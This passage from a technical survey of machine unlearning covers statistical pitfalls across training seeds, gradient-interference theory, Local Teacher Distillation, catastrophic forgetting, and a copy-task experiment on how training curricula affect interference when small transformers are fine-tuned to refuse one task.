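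Biologists have the same problem when they treat pregnant animals and measure the offspring. Ten pups from one treated mother are not ten independent tests of the treatment. Removal runs on one trained model are related in much the same way as pups from one litter. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed published animal experiments of this kind and found that 46% counted non-independent measurements as separate replicates, and only 22% clearly replicated the right unit.

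Researchers comparing removal methods can apply every method to the same trained models, as Andreou and colleagues did, and take the difference between methods within each model. If a model is unusually fragile under both methods, much of that effect cancels. They still need several models, because the difference between methods may vary from one model to the next. Less cancels when researchers compare curricula, because each curriculum produces its own model even if the training runs start from the same random parameters.

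### Two-peaked results

An average over several trained models may not be close to the result for any of them. In one of Andreou and colleagues' tests, SSD lowered the test accuracy of ten vision transformers by an average of 54 points relative to retraining, with a standard deviation of 46. Ten networks would give nearly these figures if six of them lost 90 points and four lost nothing. A developer who expected a loss of about 54 points would then be wrong about every network.

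*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports results with two peaks across training seeds and treats them as a mixture of successful and failed runs. It analyses the probability of success separately from the performance of the successful runs. The same approach suits interference, because a curriculum might reduce how often damage occurs or how severe it is.

A comparison that leaves out failed models describes only how the successful ones behave, and it can leave few to compare. Bruijns and colleagues measured interference only in models that had learned both copy tasks, 100 from one curriculum and 22 from the other. If the two groups have equal variances, this comparison is about as precise as one with 36 models from each. Cadet and colleagues kept failures visible in their ranking by putting any method that did not produce ten usable models in a separate group.

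Averaging can also shrink a temporary peak. Suppose one model refuses 80% of the kept task at the second test, another refuses 80% at the fifth, and neither refuses anything at other times. The average curve then peaks at only 40%. Researchers can avoid this by finding each model's peak before averaging, as Bruijns and colleagues did when they varied the training settings.

A success rate needs a different confidence interval from an average score. The usual normal approximation, for a share p of n models that succeed, is p ± 1.96 · √[p(1 − p)/n]. If all ten of ten models succeed, this interval has zero width, even though ten successes don't rule out failure. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 72% to 100% in the same case. Bruijns and colleagues used the normal approximation for groups of ten models. Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise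 against it for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. They found that bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed data, also did poorly, and that Bayesian intervals and better-suited classical ones were much more reliable.

### Reading error bars

Bruijns and colleagues show standard deviations around their refusal curves, standard errors in their tests of other training settings, and 95% confidence intervals in a second experiment on rule-following. These measure different things, so the lengths of the error bars are not comparable. The standard deviation describes the spread of the data, while the standard error describes the precision of their average (Habibzadeh, 2025, *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*). The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent units.

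With a total variance of 12, the standard deviation between models is about 3.5 points whether the researcher trains ten models or a hundred. Going from ten to a hundred reduces the standard error from 1.1 points to 0.35 and narrows the 95% confidence interval from about ±2.5 points to ±0.7. A developer who will train and release one model should look at the standard deviation or, better, every model's score. The confidence interval for the difference between the averages is more useful for deciding whether a curriculum reduces interference in general.

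Error bars of one standard error either side of the average are easy to overinterpret. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* notes that they form a 68% confidence interval in large samples but only a 58% interval with three observations. The bars for two curricula can be separate even when the difference between the averages is small enough to occur often by chance.

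## Theory: why a change to one task reaches its neighbours

Removing one task changes parameters that the kept task also uses. The effect of a single small training step on the kept task depends on the gradients of both tasks.

### One gradient step

Let K be the loss on the kept task and R the loss that the removal method minimises. One step of gradient descent moves the parameters from θ to θ − η∇R, where ∇R is the gradient of R and η is the learning rate. Expanding K around θ gives

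change in K = −η (∇K · ∇R) + (η²/2) ∇Rᵀ H ∇R + smaller terms

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries of two lists and adds the results. H contains the second derivatives of K, which describe K's curvature. Halving η halves the first term but quarters the second, so for small steps the first term dominates unless it is zero.

In gradient ascent, R is the negative of the loss F on the forget set, so the first-order change in the kept loss is +η (∇K · ∇F). If ∇F = (2, 1, 0), ∇K = (1, 1, 0) and η = 0.01, one step raises the kept loss by about 0.03. A positive inner product means that ordinary training on either task would have improved the other, so gradient ascent on the forget set worsens both. In refusal fine-tuning, R is the loss on the refusals, and the kept loss rises if ∇K · ∇R is negative. This happens in the copy experiment if learning to refuse last-letter problems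 makes correct first-letter answers less likely.

The first-order change is zero if the two tasks use entirely separate parameters. It is also zero if the contributions from shared parameters cancel, as with ∇F = (2, 1, 0) and ∇K = (1, −2, 5), or if the kept loss is at a minimum, where ∇K = 0. A well-trained model is often close to such a minimum, so curvature can cause much of the early damage.

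Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, measured the cosine between the gradients of the forget and retain losses. It was positive in every setting they tried, but low when they removed a whole class of images and high when they removed a random tenth of the images or some of the invented authors in TOFU. Gradient projection methods remove the part of each forgetting step that lies along the retain gradient, leaving only the curvature term in the change to the retain loss.

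A linear model predicts θ · x from a list of features x. With the loss (θ · x − y)², where y is the label, the gradient is 2rx, and r = θ · x − y is the residual. For a retained example q and a deleted example f, the inner product of the gradients is 4 r_q r_f (x_q · x_f), so it depends on how similar the two feature lists are and on the model's error on each example. In a neural network, x can stand for the representation that enters the last layer.

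### Gradient ascent on one deleted example

Dolgova and Stich extended this argument to many steps and compared the result with retraining. Their proposition on gradient ascent assumes that:

- each label is a fixed linear function of the features plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ²
- the feature lists are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and an invertible covariance matrix
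- there are more examples than features
- the original and retrained models are the least-squares solutions with and without the deleted example
- removal takes T steps of gradient ascent at a constant learning rate on the one deleted example, with no retain data.

Each step moves θ by 2η r_f x_f. This multiplies the residual on the deleted example by 1 + 2η‖x_f‖², and adds 2η r_f (x_q · x_f) to the residual on a retained example. Adding up the T steps, then squaring and averaging over the noise, gives

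expected excess loss on q = (x_q · x_f)² · c · σ² + O(1/n)

c = {[(1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)^T − 1] / ‖x_f‖²}²

The excess is measured against the retrained model, and c is the same for every retained example. The remainder shrinks in probability as the number of examples n grows. It includes the effect of retraining, because deleting one example from a large dataset hardly changes the least-squares solution. It also includes the product r_q r_f from the one-step argument, because residuals on two different examples are almost uncorrelated. This leaves the square of the inner product outside the remainder.

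Suppose the deleted example is (1, 0), the learning rate is 0.05 and T = 10 steps. Each step multiplies the example's residual by 1.1, so a residual of 1 grows to 2.59 and the prediction rises by 1.59. Only the first entry of θ changes, so the prediction for a neighbour at (0.8, 0.6) rises by 0.8 · 1.59 = 1.27, and the prediction for (0, 1) stays the same. Leaving out the remainder, the expected excess loss is 0.64 · 2.54σ² = 1.63σ² for the neighbour and zero for (0, 1). An example at (−0.8, 0.6) would have the same expected excess loss as the neighbour, because squaring removes the sign. Twenty steps instead of ten would make these losses about 13 times as large.

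These are averages over the noise in the labels, so gradient ascent can still reduce the loss on a particular retained example if it pushes the prediction towards the label.

### Random labels and the span of the forget set

For random labels, Dolgova and Stich used two-class logistic regression, which computes a logit, θ · x, and converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). They assumed that there are at least as many features as examples, the opposite of the gradient-ascent case, and that the examples' feature lists are linearly independent. A model can therefore match any set of target logits exactly. The original and retrained models match the same targets on the retained examples. Removal then trains only on the forget set, choosing each example's label by a fair coin toss at every step.

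If there is no weight decay (a common setting that shrinks all parameters slightly at each step), the result for a retained example q is

logit of q after removal − logit of q after retraining = Σᵢ αᵢ · (change in the logit of deleted example i)

The coefficients are α = (X_F X_Fᵀ)⁻¹ X_F x_q, where the rows of X_F are the feature lists of the deleted examples. They give the projection of x_q onto the span of the forget set, meaning all weighted sums of those feature lists. Every update to θ is such a sum, so θ moves only within the span, and only the part of x_q inside the span affects how much the model's output for x_q changes.

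If the only deleted example is at (1, 0), α is 0.8 for a retained example at (0.8, 0.6) and 0 for one at (0, 1). If training on random labels lowers the deleted example's logit from 3 to 1, the logit of the example at (0.8, 0.6) falls by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If that logit started at 2.5, the example's probability drops from 0.92 to 0.71.

When several examples are deleted, a retained example's similarity to each one can understate the risk to it. Suppose the forget set is (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A retained example at (0.6, 0.6, 0.53) has an inner product of only 0.6 with each, but its projection onto their span has length 0.85.

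Weight decay adds a term that affects retained examples whether or not they are close to the forget set. The damage is concentrated near the forget set only while this term is smaller than the effect of the random labels. θ converges to zero if training continues indefinitely with some weight decay, unbiased gradients with bounded noise, and step sizes that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. The model then gives every example a probability of one half, so random labels do not lead to the retrained model, however long training runs.

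The same coefficients determine how much the result varies between unlearning seeds. With one deleted example, a retained example's logit has 0.64 times the variance of the deleted example's logit if α = 0.8, and no variance if α = 0. Results should therefore vary most between removal runs for the closest neighbours.

### What retained data repairs

Dolgova and Stich then added all the retained examples, with their true targets, to the random-label training. They kept the other assumptions, let training converge, and took the limit as weight decay goes to zero. In that limit, the model matches the retrained model on every retained example.

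It need not agree on new examples. Here they also assumed that the retrained model has the smallest θ (by length) that matches the retained targets, and that the new example is a weighted sum of training examples. Write x_q = x_R + x_F, where x_R is the part made from retained examples and x_F the part made from deleted ones. Then

logit after removal = logit after retraining − θ_retrain · x_F

Suppose the only retained example is (0.8, 0.6), with a target logit of 2, and the deleted example is (1, 0). Retraining gives θ = (1.6, 1.2). Removal with random labels gives the deleted example an average target probability of one half, or a logit of 0. It converges to θ = (0, 3.33), which gives a logit of 2 on the retained example and 0 on the deleted one. For a new example at (0.96, 0.28), the retrained model's logit is 1.87, a probability of 87%, while the random-label model's is 0.93, or 72%.

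The logit for a new example at (0, 1) rises from 1.2 to 3.33, a larger change, even though this example is perpendicular to the deleted one. Once training includes retained data, the damage to a new example depends on how much of the deleted example is needed to build it, which is not the same as how similar the two are. Deletion does no damage to an example that can be built from retained examples alone. Retain data should therefore protect a kept task best when it covers the full variety of that task.

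Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derived a related formula for methods that minimise the retain loss minus ρ times the forget loss. For linear regression with one deleted example f, the difference from the retrained model's prediction on any example a is

(ρ/n) · k_af · e / [1 − (ρ/n) · k_ff], where k_af = x_aᵀ H_r⁻¹ x_f

Here e is the retrained model's residual on the deleted example, and H_r is the curvature of the retain loss, including a penalty on large parameters. The formula holds only if (ρ/n) · k_ff is below 1. The inverse of H_r gives more weight to directions in which the retained data vary little. For example, if the deleted example is (1, 1), the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same inner product with it. But if H_r is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.5, the prediction for (0, 1) changes eight times as much as the prediction for (1, 0).

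An approximate version of this formula predicted the changes on retained examples with correlations of 0.72 to 0.97 in small tests on two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, where forgetting was weak enough to keep the model near the retrained one. Plain inner products did worse. The formula did not work for pure gradient ascent run to convergence, because nothing keeps the model near the retrained one. For the language model Llama-3.2-1B, scores computed before removal predicted how retained examples would rank by amount of change, but with a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.49. Each example's loss predicted the ranking about as well. The theory therefore has some predictive value for large models, but it is not yet accurate enough to predict which examples will get worse.

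### Local Teacher Distillation

In the two-point example, the retrained model gives the deleted example a logit of 1.6, but training on random labels pushes it to 0. If removal had trained towards 1.6, the result would have matched the retrained model everywhere. Dolgova and Stich consider this mismatch between the forget-set targets and the retrained model's predictions the main cause of the damage. In their account, the error spreads to nearby examples through shared representations.

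Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail's results support this. When they deleted a whole class of digits instead of a random set, the retrained model's error on the deleted examples was 4.6 times as large, while their estimates of the overlap between examples were only 1.3 to 1.6 times as large. Much of the extra deviation in the class experiments therefore probably came from the larger errors. In refusal training, however, the mismatch is deliberate, because the developer wants a response that no retrained model would give. The developer therefore can't limit interference by choosing better targets for the removed task, and has to rely on retain data and greater separation between the tasks.

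For data deletion, the ideal target is the retrained model's own prediction, but obtaining it would require retraining. Local Teacher Distillation approximates it with a small model, called the teacher:

1. Average the original network's representations of the forget set, and select the retained examples with the highest cosine similarity to that average (1,000 in the main experiment).
2. Train a small network from scratch on those examples, using their true labels.
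3. Run it on the forget set and record the probabilities it gives to each class, keeping the three largest and rescaling them to add up to 1.
4. Fine-tune the original network on all the retained examples with their true labels and on the forget set with the teacher's probabilities.

The choice of close neighbours also comes from the linear analysis. With one deleted example and a teacher trained on one retained example, the bound on the error is proportional to √(1 − cos²), where cos is the cosine similarity between the two examples. To choose the number of neighbours without retraining, Dolgova and Stich took one gradient-ascent step on a copy of the network and checked at which similarity levels accuracy fell most.

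### The image experiments

On MNIST, Dolgova and Stich deleted the digit 9 with 120 steps of gradient ascent or 300 steps of training on random labels, and repeated each experiment ten times. The digits whose representations were closest to those of 9 lost the most accuracy relative to retraining. This trend covers only nine digits, which also differ in other ways.

They also repeated the couch experiment on CIFAR-100 with 90% of the couch photographs deleted instead of half. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the couch photographs that remained in the training data, the deleted ones and new ones.

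| Method | Half deleted: remaining | Half deleted: deleted | Half deleted: new | 90% deleted: remaining | 90% deleted: deleted | 90% deleted: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 | 98.8 | 17.2 | 17.8 |
| Random labels | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 | 68.0 | 46.4 | 26.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 | 32.4 | 24.8 | 16.0 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 | 75.6 | 11.4 | 9.4 |

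With half the photographs deleted, Local Teacher Distillation differed from retraining by an average of 4.9 points over the three couch scores, compared with 12.4 for the next best method. It took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining. With 90% deleted, it was still the closest to retraining (12.5 points against 20.5), but it lost 23 points on the remaining couches.

The tuning rule may have exaggerated the damage done by the other methods. For every method, Dolgova and Stich chose the settings with the lowest accuracy on the deleted photographs, as long as accuracy stayed above 70% on the remaining couches and above 90% on all retained photographs. The rule therefore allowed a method to lose almost 30 points of accuracy on the nearest neighbours if that made it forget more of the deleted photographs.

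A more direct test of the diagnosis is to change only the teacher's training data. When trained on the 1,000 nearest neighbours, the teacher recognised 47.9% of the deleted couches, almost the same as the retrained network. When trained on 1,000 random examples or 1,000 very distant ones, it recognised almost none. In all three cases, the final networks scored between 96% and 98% on the remaining couches, as the theory predicts for examples included in the fine-tuning. On new couches, accuracy was 43.0% with the nearest neighbours and about 38% with the random or distant examples. This difference is in the predicted direction, but it is weak evidence because the scores varied by 4 to 6 points between runs.

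Five more classes (oak trees, apples, hamsters, roads and sharks) show the same difference between trained and new examples. Across all six classes, Local Teacher Distillation's accuracy on the remaining photographs of the class was within 4 points of the retrained network's, but on new photographs it was 5 to 13 points lower. The results for random labels fit the theory less well. That method's running time was close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that it also trained on the retained data, yet on couches it lowered accuracy more on the remaining photographs than on new ones. The resulting network still recognised 73% of the deleted couches, so its accuracy on new couches may have stayed high because the forgetting was incomplete.

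The teacher also has to be free of information from the deleted data. When Dolgova and Stich built a teacher on the original network's representations, it recognised 98.5% of the deleted couches, because those representations already contained information about them. Using the labels of the 1,000 nearest neighbours as targets instead of a teacher left accuracy on the deleted couches at 67.1%, about 20 points too high.

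### Forgetting at intermediate similarity

Earlier research on continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another, found that forgetting can be worst when the tasks are moderately similar. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) began with two results that seemed to conflict. A network trained to distinguish two kinds of object forgot less when it next learned two other kinds of object than when it learned two kinds of animal. But when a network had learned two animal classes and two object classes together, training it on two new object classes reduced accuracy on the old object classes more than on the animal classes.

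They argued that the similarity between two tasks depends on how the network represents them. Training only on objects gave the first network no pressure to represent animals differently, so both new tasks were fairly close to the old one, and the slightly less similar task did more harm. The other network had learned to separate animals from objects, which protected what it had learned about animals. To test this explanation, they blended the images and labels of a new task with those of the old one in different proportions, and forgetting peaked at an intermediate blend. They also added a third category of miscellaneous images to the original training, which encouraged the network to represent new images differently and reduced forgetting.

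*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) reproduced the peak in forgetting in a model simple enough to analyse with equations. A small network learned to imitate one fixed network and then another, using the same first-layer weights for both but separate output weights for each. Forgetting was small when the two fixed networks had identical or perpendicular first-layer weights, and largest in between.

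A linear example with two training examples explains the peak. Let both have length 1, with an angle φ between them, and let the same unknown linear rule generate both labels without noise. A model that starts at zero fits the first example exactly and then the second. Its squared error on the first is then proportional to

cos²φ · sin²φ

The cosine measures how much a change for one example affects the other, and the sine measures how much the model still has to learn. The error is zero at 90°, where there is no overlap, and at 0°, where there is nothing left to learn. It is largest at 45°, and at 10° it is about an eighth of that. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) proves a general version of this result for two tasks, and finds that the angle with the largest error moves towards zero if training keeps alternating between them. *A Theoretical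 Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2020) finds the same two factors in neural networks that behave almost linearly during training. Forgetting grows with the overlap, but is zero if the network already predicts the new task perfectly.

This is consistent with Dolgova and Stich's finding that closer examples are harmed more. When a network learns a new task very similar to an old one, the two usually have similar answers, so the network has little to change. In removal, the new target contradicts what the model has learned, however similar the kept task is. If removal changes the deleted example's logit by a fixed amount D, the squared change on a neighbour is D²cos²φ. Without the sine factor, this is largest at 0° instead of at an intermediate angle.

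Whether similarity between tasks increases or reduces forgetting depends on whether the tasks also call for similar answers. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) measured similarity by how many classes a later task shared with the original, and forgetting rose as that number fell. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) varied a second task between identical to the original and its exact reverse, and forgetting was greatest at the reverse. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) attributes the worst interference to tasks that share features but use them in incompatible ways. Refusing one copy task while solving the other comes close to this case, since the same strings require different responses.

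The amount of forgetting also depends on when it is measured. Lee and colleagues found that peak forgetting during training was greatest for tasks that were very similar but not identical, while forgetting at the end of training was greatest for moderately similar tasks. Very similar tasks can cause large errors that further training corrects. This matches the pattern in the copy experiment, where some models refused first-letter problems early in fine-tuning and later recovered, although Lee and colleagues' networks were learning a second task and had no retain data.

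## A controlled experiment with two copy tasks

How strongly two tasks interfere depends on how the model represents them, which may in turn depend on how it learned them. Bruijns and colleagues tested this by training small transformers from scratch, which let them vary the order of learning while keeping the tasks and architecture the same.

### The tasks and the network

Each training sequence contains four solved strings and an unsolved one, the query. These are two of the researchers' examples:

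| Task | Solved strings | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first letter | kqzbn:k fhdsi:f owrxc:o vutpl:v | jaegm: | j |
| Copy the last letter | oebmq:q ucpiv:v nrdsa:a ywhpz:z | gxlkt: | t |

The loss counts only the model's prediction of the symbol after the final colon. Each string is five symbols drawn at random from an alphabet of 50, with repeats allowed. The five strings in a sequence are all different and follow the same rule. Including the colons, the answers and a separator after each answer, a sequence is 38 tokens long. One solved string is usually enough to identify the rule, because the first and last symbols are the same in only one string in 50.

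There are more than 300 million possible strings, so a model cannot do well on new sequences by memorizing old ones. It has to infer the rule from the solved strings, an ability known as in-context learning. A model that always copied the last letter would solve every last-letter problem but only about 2% of first-letter problems. The researchers therefore counted a model as successful only if it reached 90% accuracy on both tasks, measured on 500 new sequences drawn equally from the two.

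The network is a transformer with two layers; networks with one layer could not solve the task. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. The representation at each position has 128 numbers. Each attention block has four heads of 32 dimensions, and each feed-forward block has 512 hidden units with the GELU activation function. The network learns its position embeddings, and dropout switches off a random tenth of the activations during training. The network has roughly 400,000 parameters, and one training run took about 20 minutes on a single graphics card.

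The remaining settings are below. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and AdamW is a common variant of gradient descent.

| Setting | Learning to copy | Learning to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Training sequences | 20,000 | 20,000 new ones |
| Epochs | 120 | 3 |
| Task mixture | Set by the curriculum | 90% refused task, 10% kept task |
| Optimizer | AdamW (β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999) | Same |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
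| Batch size | 64 | 64 |
| Weight decay | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Limit on gradient length | 1.0 | 1.0 |

### The two curricula

In the balanced curriculum, half of the sequences are first-letter problems throughout. In the main imbalanced curriculum, the share of first-letter problems in epoch e is

- 0.10 up to epoch 10
- 0.10 + 0.40 · (e − 10)/80 from epoch 10 to epoch 90
- 0.50 from epoch 90 to epoch 120.

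At epoch 50, for example, 30% of the sequences are first-letter problems. Both curricula end with the same mixture, but averaged over the 120 epochs, first-letter problems make up a third of the imbalanced curriculum and half of the balanced one. So if the imbalanced models learn to copy first letters more reliably, it is not because they saw more first-letter examples.

A model that can copy letters but can't yet tell which rule applies does best by splitting its probability between the first and last letters in the same proportions as the mixture. In the balanced curriculum, this means giving each letter 50%, for a loss of 0.69. At the start of the imbalanced curriculum, it means giving the last letter 90%, for an average loss of 0.33.

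The models did go through these stages. Early in the imbalanced curriculum, they gave most of their probability to the last letter even on first-letter problems, then gradually learned to tell the tasks apart. The balanced models split their probability evenly between the two letters. Some slowly learned the difference, but most were still guessing on new sequences when training ended. The researchers call these memorizing models, because a model that sees the same 20,000 sequences in every epoch can memorize their answers without learning the rule.

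### How many models learned both tasks

All 100 models trained on the imbalanced curriculum learned both tasks, compared with 22 of the 100 trained on the balanced one. The 95% Wilson intervals for these success rates are 96% to 100% and 15% to 31%, and no reasonable choice of interval would make the two ranges overlap. In the simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the usual 95% normal interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 data points. For 22 out of 100, a Bayesian interval that treats all success rates as equally likely beforehand is almost identical to the Wilson interval.

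The main text reports 100 models per curriculum, but the appendix reports 30. The appendix's total of 30 hours of computing for three curricula matches 30 runs of 20 minutes each per curriculum. The researchers may have added models later without updating the appendix. The difference in success rates would be clear with either number, but the refusal results depend more on which is correct, because at a 22% success rate, 30 balanced runs would leave only six or seven models to test.

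### Refusal fine-tuning

The researchers then fine-tuned each successful model to refuse one of the tasks. In every sequence of the refused task, they replaced the answer to the query with a reserved refusal symbol. They left the answers to the kept task unchanged. The solved strings still showed the correct letters for both tasks, so the model could use them to decide whether to refuse. A training set of 20,000 sequences contained about 18,000 refusals and 2,000 kept-task problems. Three epochs at 64 sequences per step come to about 940 steps. The researchers trained models to refuse last-letter problems in one set of runs and first-letter problems in the other.

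Whichever task was being removed, the balanced models began to refuse the kept task as well, and their accuracy on it fell. As fine-tuning continued, they went back to solving the kept task while still refusing the other one. The imbalanced models rarely refused the kept task at any point, and their accuracy on it hardly changed.

Before fine-tuning, the balanced models copied at least as well as the imbalanced ones. The successful models from both curricula averaged 99.6% on first-letter problems. On last-letter problems, the balanced models averaged 99.2% and the imbalanced ones 98.4%. A developer could not have told from these scores alone that one group was more fragile.

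The mixture of training examples may explain why the damage was temporary. A model that refused everything would be right on 90% of the fine-tuning sequences. If it gave the refusal symbol a probability of 0.9 on every problem and the correct letter the remaining 0.1, its average loss would be 0.33. Before fine-tuning, a model that gives the refusal symbol a probability of one in a thousand has an average loss of about 6.2. Refusing everything therefore removes about 95% of the loss, and only the last 5% requires the model to treat the two tasks differently. A model that represents them almost identically will probably make the large improvement first and separate the tasks later, when the kept-task examples account for most of the remaining loss. Refusing everything would have reduced the imbalanced models' loss just as much, but they already represented the tasks differently, so a change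 that produced refusals on one had little effect on the other.

On this account, the 10% of kept-task examples drive the recovery but can't prevent the initial damage. The researchers tested other settings but did not vary that percentage, so they have not shown how much the recovery depends on it. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in larger transformers that had learned facts about invented people. When these models were fine-tuned on new people, their performance on the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps. Mixing in data about the original people reduced the final loss of knowledge but did not prevent the initial collapse. The mechanism may be different, because those models were learning new facts instead of refusals, and Zucchet and colleagues traced the damage mainly to the feed-forward blocks.

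### Changing the curriculum and the data

The researchers repeated the experiment with other mixtures and with new data in every epoch. The intervals in the table are 95% Wilson intervals for the success rate.

| Mixture | Learned both tasks | Interval | Over-refusal of the kept task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly last-letter, fading to 50:50 | 100 of 100 | 96–100% | Low throughout |
| 50:50 throughout | 22 of 100 | 15–31% | Higher, then recovers |
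| Mostly first-letter, fading to 50:50 | 30 of 30 | 89–100% | Low throughout |
| 15% first-letter throughout | 5 of 5 | 57–100% | Low |
| 85% first-letter throughout | 5 of 5 | 57–100% | Low |
| Mostly last-letter, fading, new data each epoch | 19 of 20 | 76–99% | Not reported |
| 50:50, new data each epoch | 0 of 20 | 0–16% | No models to test |

Starting with first-letter problems instead of last-letter ones gave much the same results, whichever task the models later learned to refuse, so the benefit doesn't depend on one copy task being a better starting point. It also doesn't depend on more practice on the kept task. In the main imbalanced curriculum, models saw twice as many last-letter problems as first-letter ones, yet over-refusal was low whichever task they had to keep.

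The constant mixtures test whether more varied data explains the imbalanced models' success. When the mixture changes during training, the researchers have to reassign sequences from one task to the other, so the models see more varied data than a fixed set would provide. Models trained on a constant 15:85 or 85:15 mixture had no such reassignment, and all ten learned both tasks, though more slowly than with a fading mixture. Ten successes in ten runs would be extremely unlikely if the true success rate were 22%. The refusal results for these mixtures are less certain because there were only five models of each kind.

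Balanced models that succeed tend to learn the tasks slowly, so they might be fragile simply because they have had less practice since learning them. The constant-mixture models also learned more slowly than those in the main imbalanced curriculum, but they still showed little over-refusal. This makes lack of practice a less likely explanation, though it doesn't rule it out. Giving the successful balanced models more copy training before teaching them to refuse would test this directly.

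With new data in every epoch, a model can't succeed on the training set by memorizing it. If memorization had been holding the balanced models back, this should have helped, but none of the 20 learned both tasks within 120 epochs. If the success rate had still been 22%, the chance of 20 failures in a row would have been less than 1%, so new data probably made learning harder. Overfitting therefore can't fully explain the balanced models' failures. The result surprised the researchers, because more varied data usually helps transformers learn to infer a task from examples. They suggest that partly memorizing the training set may help a model find the general solution. Because none of these models succeeded, the experiment couldn't test whether balanced training on unlimited data leads to over-refusal.

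### Changing the training settings

The researchers also varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay, network width and starting mixture one at a time, keeping the others at their original values and using ten models for each setting. They then repeated all the tests with four-layer networks.

The balanced models also learned both tasks consistently with some settings, particularly some learning rates. In both two-layer and four-layer networks, however, far fewer settings worked for the balanced curriculum than for the imbalanced one. The 22% success rate therefore applies to one set of choices, not to balanced training in general. The researchers changed only one setting at a time, so they may have missed combinations that would suit the balanced curriculum, such as a larger batch with a higher learning rate.

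Not all balanced models over-refused either. In some, different parts of the network specialised in different tasks, and these models over-refused less. A balanced curriculum seems to make entanglement likely but not inevitable.

### Comparing only the models that succeeded

The refusal comparison reasonably leaves out the 78 balanced models that failed to learn both tasks, since a model can't lose an ability it never had. But this means the researchers compared all the imbalanced models with only the minority of balanced ones that had learned both tasks.

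Medical researchers have the same problem when they measure quality of life in a trial in which some patients die. Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026), in *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework*, explain why comparing treated and untreated survivors does not measure the effect of treatment. Some patients may survive only if they receive the treatment, so the treated survivors include a kind of patient that the untreated survivors do not. Quality of life could therefore differ between the groups even if the treatment had no effect on it. The usual remedy is to estimate the effect only for "always-survivors", the patients who would survive with or without the treatment. These patients are hard to identify because no patient is observed under both conditions.

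With neural networks, researchers can use the same training seed under both curricula and observe both outcomes. An always-survivor is then a seed that produces a successful model under both. Every imbalanced model succeeded, so any seed that succeeds under the balanced curriculum is almost certainly an always-survivor. The cleanest comparison would match each of the 22 successful balanced models with the imbalanced model from the same seed and leave out the other 78 imbalanced models.

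Even without this matching, the selection of seeds can distort the result only to a limited extent. Over-refusal can't be negative, so the average over any 22 of the imbalanced models is at most 100/22, or about 4.5, times the average over all 100. For instance, if peak over-refusal averaged 2% across the imbalanced models, the average for the matching 22 could be at most 9.1%, and only if the other 78 showed none. Since over-refusal stayed low across the imbalanced models, the selection is unlikely to account for a large difference between the curricula.

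This argument covers only the 22 seeds that succeed under balanced training. It doesn't show whether the other 78 models would have separated the tasks better or worse than those 22 if they had learned both. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* (Pham, Kahan and colleagues, 2025) describes other ways to handle such cases, two of which fit this experiment.

One approach is to estimate what would have happened if no patient had died. Pham and colleagues warn that this may have no clear meaning in a cancer trial, because nobody can specify how the deaths would have been avoided. But with neural networks, researchers can run the equivalent experiment. They could train the unsuccessful models for longer, or use a learning rate at which nearly all balanced models succeed, and then compare the curricula again. The tests of other settings found such learning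 rates. A comparison restricted to them would be a better test than the main comparison because it would exclude few models from either group.

The other option is to give failed models the worst possible score, as a trial might do for patients who die. If the 78 failed models each counted as 100% over-refusal and the successful ones averaged 50%, the balanced curriculum would score 89%. This score might suit a developer who wants to know how often a curriculum produces a usable model, but it is a poor measure of interference because most of it comes from models failing to learn the tasks in the first place.

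### Order and frequency

The constant mixtures show that the curriculum doesn't need to change over time. When one task supplies 85% of the examples, the model tends to learn that task first and the rare one later, which the researchers call an implicit curriculum. This suggests that the benefit comes from learning the tasks one after the other, which both the fading and the constant mixtures encourage.

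Unequal frequency remains a possible explanation because every imbalanced mixture in this experiment also gave the model more examples of one task in total. A curriculum that began at 10:90 and ended at 90:10 would separate the two explanations by keeping the learning sequential while making the totals equal. The researchers did match the total amount of each kind of data in their second experiment, which used synthetic sentences.

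Other experiments support the idea that unequal frequency helps a model get started. Zucchet and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters on short biographies of invented people. It first learned which birthplaces, employers and other attributes were common overall, then made no visible progress for a long time before it began to learn facts about individuals. During this plateau, it was developing the attention patterns it needed to look up a fact by a person's name. The plateau was shorter if some people appeared more often than others, or if training began with only some of the people. The balanced copy models may have been stuck on a similar plateau, able to copy letters but not yet able to use the solved strings.

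This evidence concerns only learning speed. Zucchet and colleagues argue that imbalance helps because the model can reuse what it develops for the frequent people when it learns about the rest. Such reuse would make two tasks more entangled, so a shorter plateau alone does not explain why the imbalanced copy models were better protected from interference.

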